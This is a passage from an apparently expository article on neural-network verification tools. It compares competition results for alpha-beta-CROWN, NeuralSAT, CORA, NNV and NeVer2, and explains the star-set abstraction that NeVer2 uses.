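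Solve rates also depend heavily on settings. Duong and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on the benchmarks of the 2024 competition, once with settings its developers had tuned for each benchmark and once with the defaults. It solved all 194 NN4Sys checks with the tuned settings but only eight with the defaults. NeuralSAT solved all 194 without tuning in the same experiment, but only 120 in the 2025 competition, which used a different machine and different time limits.

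Making a verifier faster can make it less reliable. One of the 2025 benchmarks consists of 50 problems with hidden counterexamples, so the correct answer is always "unsafe". α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to every one, but NeuralSAT declared 12 of the networks safe and CORA declared 18 safe. Kaulen and colleagues list requiring checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

### pyNeVer and NeVer2

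Pulina and Tacchella's group also stopped using boxes. The two built the verifier pyNeVer with Dario Guidotti, and it became the core of a larger program, NeVer2 (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2024). Like NeVer, NeVer2 combines training and verification in one tool. Engineers can draw a network on screen, train it, and check properties without knowing how verification works.

It also keeps the theory of 2010. Demarchi and colleagues still define an abstraction map, a concretization map and an abstract network, and their condition for a consistent abstraction has the same form as the original one. The difference lies in the sets that the abstract network computes with. NeVer used intervals, and its successors use star sets, each of which can represent any bounded convex region with flat sides, meaning one without dents or holes. A star set contains all the points

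c + Vx with Cx ≤ d,

where c is a centre, the columns of V are directions, and the inequalities limit how far one may go in each direction.

In the toy network, the two weighted sums are 2x and x. Their star set has centre (0, 0) and the single direction (2, 1), with x between −1 and 1. This line segment contains exactly the pairs that can occur, while the corresponding box also contains impossible pairs such as (2, −1). A layer of weighted sums changes only the centre c and the directions V, so star sets pass through it without losing precision.

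When a ReLU neuron's input can be either positive or negative, the exact method splits the star set in two, while the looser triangle approximation keeps a single star set but adds a variable and some error. NeVer2 offers a complete analysis that always splits, a fast one that never splits, and a mixed one that splits on at most one neuron per layer. These levels of precision correspond to NeVer's parameter p, but the finest level is exact for ReLU.

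The complete analysis can double the number of star sets at every such neuron, so it also grows combinatorially. Demarchi and colleagues compared it with α,β-CROWN and with NNV, which also uses star sets. They allowed 15 minutes per check.

| Benchmark | Neurons | Checks | NeVer2, complete | NNV | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 172 | 100 | 61 | 170 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 30–90 | 15 | 15 | – | – |
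| Cartpole | 128 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lunar Lander | 192 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 |
| Dubins Rejoin | 768 | 96 | 6 | 2 | 96 |
| Drone hovering | 48–448 | 16 | 12 | 12 | 16 |

NeVer2 solved 332 of the 499 checks, NNV solved 271 and α,β-CROWN solved 482. The mixed analysis, which had looked promising on the nine checks in 2021, proved only 196 properties, 17 more than the fast analysis. On Dubins Rejoin, whose first layer alone has 256 neurons, splitting required too much computation for NeVer2. In the cruise-control checks, the permitted inputs do not form a box. NeVer2 could represent them directly, but the other two tools could not read the problem.

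In the 2024 competition, NeVer2 came last of eight tools, with 262.3 points against 1,200 for α,β-CROWN. The scoring gives every benchmark equal weight, so a tool that supports few kinds of network loses points even if it handles those well. NeVer2 was not ranked in 2025.

Both pyNeVer and NeVer2 include an abstraction for sigmoids. But Demarchi and colleagues acknowledge that, among current benchmarks, NeVer2 can verify only some of those with feed-forward ReLU networks.
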